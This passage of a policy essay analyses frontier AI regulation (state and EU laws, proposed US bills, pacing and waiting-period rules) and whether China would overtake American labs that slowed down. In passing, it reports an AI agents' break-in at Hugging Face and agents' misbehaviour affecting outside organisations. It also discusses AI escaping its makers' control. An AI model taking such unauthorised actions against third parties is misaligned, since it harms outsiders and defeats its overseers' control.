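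In practice, companies' compliance with government control over releases was hardly voluntary. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay the model's full launch and split the release into restricted tiers. Nolan says the administration acted with few rules and little transparency.

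These restrictions probably changed the order and timing of releases more than the speed of the race. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by late July, and by the end of September OpenAI had launched Astra and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5. Nothing public suggests that the government stopped either company from training models or using them for research. A check before release also would not have caught the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI says it never intended to release.

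A hold on releases could still weaken the incentive to race if companies could predict it. A company gains less from finishing first if it knows its model will then wait two months for approval while rivals catch up. But companies cannot plan around a standard they have not seen, and a company that expects arbitrary treatment may hurry to release its model before officials act.

### What state and European laws require

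California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state (normally within 15 days), and regularly send it summaries of any catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

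New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, secure it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with $67 billion in revenue. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

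None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. The European law also often doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which is where the race is most intense. Thresholds based on computing power have another weakness, because better training methods let a company reach the same capability with fewer operations.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

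The main bipartisan effort that summer offered national rules in exchange for limits on state ones. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

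Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has so far not sponsored the new version. Two competing proposals appeared at the start of December: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

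| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No licence, but the government can block a dangerous model | A licence for each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
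| Limits on pace | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a shared limit. Its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally and before release. CAISI could order companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or in the resources used to build models, and to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated research.

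It is also the only one of the three for which they describe a new liability regime. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face attack, in which the victim had no contract with OpenAI.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its start date. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. All three bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. If the SAFE AI Act then became law on 1 July 2027, most of it would not apply until January 2029. Hashim and colleagues report no start dates for the other two bills.

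### Amodei's five principles

On the day he announced Anthropic's delays, Amodei published an outline of the law he would like. It has five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. *Risk assessments.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or begins to use one internally. It discloses serious incidents, and shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
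2. *Testing and auditing.* The government, or organisations it licenses, tests models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block training and internal use as well as release.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access an employee has.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A company waits before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
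5. *Pacing.* The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training is new to Amodei's proposals. In June he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed letting the government stop companies from releasing unsafe ones. By November he also wanted it to be able to stop them from building or using such models. Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes about technology, argues in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that the second and fifth parts together come close to "a license to train".

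The fourth part, a waiting period, would limit self-improvement, which companies already practice. A day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Companies could continue, but only with a model at least two or three months old.

For the fifth part, Amodei suggested in September either limiting the computing power companies spend on making models more capable, or blocking any model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers the second method. It would let a company move faster by making its models safer, which a limit on computing power would not reward. But someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and even Anthropic finds its own thresholds hard to assess.

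Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. On this point Anthropic has moved towards its critics. In June it was willing to let Congress override state safety laws if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that followed every rule could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability would be enough without regulation.

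### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft published its own plan, *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), in December. The plan criticizes the race among companies and countries for having "no clear finish line" and no rules. It calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

Microsoft proposes "graduated boundaries" for AI research. People could keep using AI to help with research they direct, but safeguards and limits would get stricter as the AI became more capable and worked more independently. Congress would also give officials powers in advance to deal with dangers nobody has yet identified. Officials would start by demanding information or tests, and could go as far as restricting a company's access to computing power.

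Microsoft's limits on autonomous research could cover companies' internal use of AI, as Amodei's would. The summary of Microsoft's plan gives no waiting period or numerical threshold, so it is hard to say how much the plan would slow anyone down. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is even vaguer about enforcement, and Parekh points out that it gives governments no role.

### What should a law measure?

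AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the July letter from AI workers, describes four kinds of rule and how each might fail.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause. A company could spend all its computing power on serving customers and none on improving its models. An inspector would only need to check what the computers were doing. The group sees the pause as a stopgap.

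Another option is to divide up each company's computing power permanently. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Because the line between safety and capability research is blurred, the company would have to publish nearly everything it did with the 25%. If it used that share to make its models more capable, its rivals would get the results too. A company could cheat by training on its customers' conversations or buying data that other companies' AI had generated, so the rule would ban both.

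A stricter version of Amodei's waiting period would let companies use a model for AI research only after, say, nine months had passed since it finished training. This would slow research little at first and more later, when AI does most of the research, which is when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much can also support the rule, since they would expect it to slow research very little. The public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it.

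The most ambitious option limits the danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might require it to stay below 1% a month. The group describes this as "enormously high", and it is. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 42\%.$$

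The group chose the figure because, in its example, racing at full speed carries a 75% risk, and the United States could reduce this to about 40% while staying ahead of China. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk limit would reward companies for using safer methods, which a rule on computing power doesn't do. But a risk limit needs assessors who can estimate an unprecedented risk and resist pressure from the companies. The waiting period seems the better compromise for a first law, because it covers internal use and an evaluator can check a model's age far more easily than its chance of ending civilisation.

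### Who would write the rules?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that the present race is likely to lead to terrible outcomes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to letting Amodei decide how fast the industry should go. His objection concerns who writes the law, so it would be met if Congress set Amodei's waiting period at nine months against Amodei's advice.

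Large companies could also gain influence without writing the statute. Microsoft wants governments to keep the final say but build on testing practices that the industry has already developed. That would save time, but officials who test models with the makers' methods may miss the same dangers the makers miss. ARI and its co-signatories worry that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies at the expense of smaller and open-source laboratories. Publishing the rules and giving larger developers heavier duties would help with this.

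### Could the government enforce them fairly?

Amodei has conceded that regulators often lack the information they need, and that rules written too early can miss the real dangers. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a slowdown today with almost no preparation, though preparing would make it cheaper and more effective. These views are compatible because counting chips takes much less expertise than judging whether a model is aligned.

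An administration could also abuse the power to block a model. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. If he could also have halted Anthropic's training runs, he could have put much more pressure on the company. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process, and in June he asked for protection against political favouritism. Officials have less opportunity to punish one company under a rule that applies automatically to everyone, such as a waiting period, than under a risk assessment.

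### The cost of going slower

Amodei also argues against delay from personal experience. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He concluded that building too fast was reckless but that not building would deprive people of cures.

The harm done by a delay depends on its length. The AI Futures Project estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait for each model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. If superintelligence also arrived two months late, and would save 6 million lives a year as in the earlier example, the wait would lead to a million deaths. It would prevent more deaths than that if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points, or one in 8,300. Someone who rejects Amodei's view of the danger could still reasonably oppose the wait.

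### Will Washington act?

Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, partly for fear of losing to China, and told the companies to police themselves when they signed the White House accord. Schiff answers that Congress made the same mistake with social media. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) argued that only legislation could make every company accept independent monitors.

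Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

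The administration's conduct may weaken its case for letting companies police themselves. It held back models from two companies in the summer, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. They report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that already need the government's permission in practice might prefer a statute that sets out how to get it.

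### Asking a court to stop the race

Non-profits including Public Citizen have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

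The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which let a judge order a company to stop a practice even if no other statute specifically bans it. The non-profits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Such warnings help protect a company if investors later claim they weren't told about the risk, but they could hurt its defense in a case about whether it is fair to impose that risk on everyone else.

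The non-profits face serious obstacles. Since 2004, private parties suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, and a catastrophe that has not happened has caused no such loss. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted resources to counter the practice it is challenging. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry's research when Congress and the state legislature have chosen not to.

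If the non-profits won, the order would bind five rival companies at once, and it could cover training as well as release. But it would not bind Microsoft or Amazon, which are not among the five and could keep training their own models.

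## Would China overtake American companies that slowed down?

No American law or court order would make Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot slow down, and much of the Trump administration considers that reason enough not to slow American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

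The argument against slowing down is that Chinese companies are only months behind, and that their government would treat an American slowdown as a chance to take the lead. Whoever built superintelligence first would gain a military and economic advantage that nobody could reverse. On this view, superintelligence would still be built if American companies slowed down, but an authoritarian government would have it first and might also be less careful about controlling it.

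This argument fails if any of its three claims is false. If China were five years behind, American companies could be cautious for years without being overtaken. If China were willing to slow down too, the two countries could make a deal. And if coming second would only cost money, Americans might accept that to avoid a greater danger.

### How far behind is China?

Dario Amodei's estimate that the American lead is 6 to 12 months is at the high end of published estimates. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the lead at 3 to 6 months. Parekh wrote in late November that it was growing from 3–6 months to about 9. Amodei has also said that China would match the abilities of Claude Mythos within 12 months, according to gentic.news.

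Recent Chinese models fit these estimates. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by early December the model led all others with published weights on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Ergo, whose weights Amazon had just published, on two coding tests. *America First*, a commentary on an earlier Moonshot release, describes the Chinese teams as extremely talented and only months behind, with far less computing power.

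These tests leave out the much stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have not released, so the real lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back as much.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at 10 to 1.

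Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, they estimated that the site had about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

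China is close behind the United States despite having far fewer chips. According to the AI Futures Project, this is partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so no single American developer has the country's whole advantage. Chinese developers also learn from American ones, which takes fewer resources than discovering everything themselves.

### What export controls have done

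Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. The controls also hold back Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

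Chinese companies have found ways round the controls. Parekh lists three: smuggling Nvidia chips, renting them in data centres just outside China, and training their own models on the answers of American ones. Renting alone will give China the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its fairly advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

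Parekh writes that in November, Washington and the American companies moved to block all three routes at once. If they succeed, the American lead should grow, but Chinese companies will have more reason to buy from Huawei. DeepSeek says Huawei's newest chips already handle a substantial part of the traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. China also has plenty of electricity, which Yew and Wen think could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it can't make up for a shortage of Huawei chips.

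Anthropic credits export controls with helping democracies keep their lead in computing power. It would also gain commercially if its Chinese rivals fell further behind. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China on faith and ignoring evidence against them.

### How much delay would the lead pay for?

If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, American companies could gain only as much extra time as they have lead. The delays that the AI Futures Project estimates for different waiting periods can be compared with a lead of 6 or 12 months:

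| What every American company does | Delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | 8% | 4% |
| Waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 33% | 17% |
| Stops for a year | 12 months | 200% | 100% |

The first two delays are to the full automation of AI research. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the later automation of most office work by 3.5 to 5 months, using up most of a 6-month lead. The United States could therefore adopt the waiting period Amodei wants without losing its lead, at least for a while, but a year's pause would use up even a 12-month lead.

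These figures assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Suppose instead that a share $k$ of it comes from learning from American companies, and that these slow to a fraction $s$ of their normal speed. Chinese companies then slow to $1-k+ks$, and a lead of $L$ months lasts for

$$\frac{L}{(1-k)(1-s)} \text{ months.}$$

The Americans gain a fraction $1-s$ of that as extra time, or $L/(1-k)$. If half of Chinese progress depended on American work ($k = 1/2$), a lead $L$ of 6 to 12 months would give the Americans 12 to 24 months of extra time, about what Amodei hopes to gain.

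Nobody knows the value of $k$. *America First* cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of why Chinese models are so close to American ones, and concludes that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too. A successful crackdown on copying would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make $k$ smaller, so Chinese companies would lose less when American ones slowed down.

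Parrack thinks the lead in months matters less than the lead in chips. A top American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety and customers. Even if China caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including ones that defend its networks.

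He also argues that going slower might not set companies back much. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A steadier pace might have prevented some of this.

Parrack considers whether China could pool its chips when American companies can't. If the United States had nine times as much computing power as China, and the largest American developer had a quarter of the American total, that developer would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China. The theft of a model's weights is a bigger problem for his argument, so he wants companies to use some of the time they gain to improve security.

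### Would China keep racing?

Some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a plan to do so, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cited his plan as proof that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

A company's ambitions can differ from its government's policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China is not behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and finds nothing like the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the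 story that China is in such a race.

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights, which gives American companies their models for free. A government racing for a decisive military advantage would presumably stop this. But it might wait until the models were good enough to matter, and a secret state project would not show up in public behaviour.

Chinese officials responded angrily when Amodei called in a September essay for slower progress and continued chip controls. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

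Both statements objected to a plan under which China would cooperate on safety while the United States kept it short of chips, but neither rejected slowing down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like under such a plan. The head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks, so part of the Chinese state takes at least some of the dangers seriously.

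The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while in China's account, AI should remain "always under human control".

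Bessent had said in September that the Chinese would not pause. After the November talks, he announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement would go further if both sides confirmed it.

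None of these talks produced a limit on training, and although they show that China will discuss the subject, they don't show that it would accept a limit. Bessent's prediction that China won't pause has never really been tested, because the United States has not offered to pause if China does.

### Would coming second be a disaster?

People fear coming second because the winner might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of this as a lead large enough for complete world domination. The best-known argument for this fear is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons, and that dictators could use it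 to conquer other countries and to control their own completely.

An advantage that large is possible. If AI sped up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. A superintelligence might find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues also cite scholars who doubt this, either because simple countermeasures would protect nuclear weapons or because spies would soon steal whatever gave one side the advantage.

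Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that Chinese projects could use AI-driven drones to "militarily dominate democracies" and would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which was carried out by an American company's agents.

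Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. Even with a better model, a country can't build drones without minerals, energy and supply lines. He also notes that Amodei expects AI to transform science and perhaps escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese government.

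That criticism is weaker if the fear is that China will build superintelligence rather than a slightly better chatbot, because superintelligence might design the factories too. But any government, including the American one, would find a system that powerful harder to control.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, turns this into a general argument against racing. Winning looks valuable because superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage, but the prospect of that advantage would also give a rival strong reason to attack before the system was finished. A system strong enough to defeat another superpower might also be strong enough to escape its makers' control. If they did control it, they could use it against their own citizens.

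Rendall and colleagues similarly divide the dangers of racing into losing the race, causing a war and losing control of AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they warn that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. They add that even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work, propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They expect countries to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If the threat worked, nobody could safely rush ahead, so coming second would matter less.

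Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects may not work. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a project, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Governments also can't easily tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might attack too early or too late.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out to show that countries might choose a moratorium for selfish reasons. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

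In the model, two countries each choose once between pausing and racing. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses avoids this risk but is slower. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and $1 - W$ if its rival does, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. Both countries lose $C$ in a disaster, so $C = 5$ means that a disaster is five times as bad as winning safely is good.

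Let $\sigma$ be uncertainty about the technology. The higher $\sigma$ is, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins. When two equal rivals make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a country that pauses while its equal rival races has an 18% chance.

A country pauses in reply to a pause if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)(1-P) - 1,$$

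and it pauses even if its rival races when

$$C \geq \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{0.15/\sigma}-1\right)(1-P) - 1.$$

With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ except where stated, the formulas give these minimum values of $C$:

| Country | Pauses if its rival does | Pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Either of two equals, if the loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
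| Either of two equals, with $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A leader with a 90% chance of winning | Any value | 1.0 |
| A follower with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

If two equal countries both think disaster would be five times as bad as winning would be good, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Diplomacy can then decide whether both pause or both race. They both race if they think disaster would be only as bad as winning would be good, and both pause without an agreement if they think it would be ten times as bad.

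Bessent's fear appears in the last two rows. If disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, a strong leader pauses whatever happens, and the follower uses the chance to race. But if disaster is four times as bad, the follower pauses too, because it expects the leader to pause and no longer thinks racing is worth the risk. The outcome therefore depends on how bad Chinese and American leaders think losing control would be. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would surely consider it more than four times as bad as winning is good.

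But leaders may not believe the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and predates Trump's return to office. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests he places a high value on $W$ and a low one on $C$.

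The model also rests on a generous assumption that two countries that pause will still compete, and that one of them will eventually build a perfectly safe superintelligence. The result therefore supports waiting until somebody can build it safely rather than banning it forever. The model leaves out the chance that a country that loses the race then builds a dangerous system of its own.

### Keep the lead, or pause and seek a deal?

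Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead, while the US government keeps its chip controls and negotiates with China. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety. He later estimated the American lead at 6 to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project proposes a different order. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume their research, but go as slowly as they could without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

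The two sides disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the American lead might provide much of that time. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn to align superintelligence with high confidence. No plausible American lead would last that long, so his approach requires China's agreement.

If American companies paused during negotiations and the talks failed after three months, the United States would have lost between a quarter and half of its lead, unless Chinese companies had slowed too. That loss seems acceptable for learning whether a deal is possible, provided the government sets a deadline. A pause with no end date would give China a reason to keep talking without signing.

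A weakness of Amodei's approach is that China has little reason to help a rival keep its lead, and chip controls may make it suspect that safety is an excuse. But if Washington gave up the controls before a deal, it would lose time and something to bargain with. It could instead offer to relax them in stages as China let inspectors in.

The United States and China can cooperate in some ways without a treaty. Neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI, and Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without permission.

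### How could each side check the other?

Inspectors would probably start with chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the Horinger site from outside, without China's help. A treaty could require each country to declare its large data centres and let inspectors count the chips inside.

Satellites can't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would also need to find out whether a site was serving customers or training a new model. They could monitor its power use and the connections between its chips, or seal some chips off. Both countries would worry that inspectors might steal secrets. Inspectors would also have to check the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would require the help of other governments.

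Like laws based on computing power, checks on chips would get weaker as training methods improved. If each year's improvements cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds, a model that needed a site the size of Horinger, with up to 286 megawatts for its AI computers, would need only about 11 megawatts three years later. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, or the treaty would have to limit research into better training methods, which is much harder to see.

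A deal could be worthwhile without catching every violation, as long as each country would discover a large secret project early enough to respond. For example, if American companies had a six-month lead and inspectors noticed within two months that China had restarted training, the companies could start again while still ahead, but they could not if inspectors took a year to notice.
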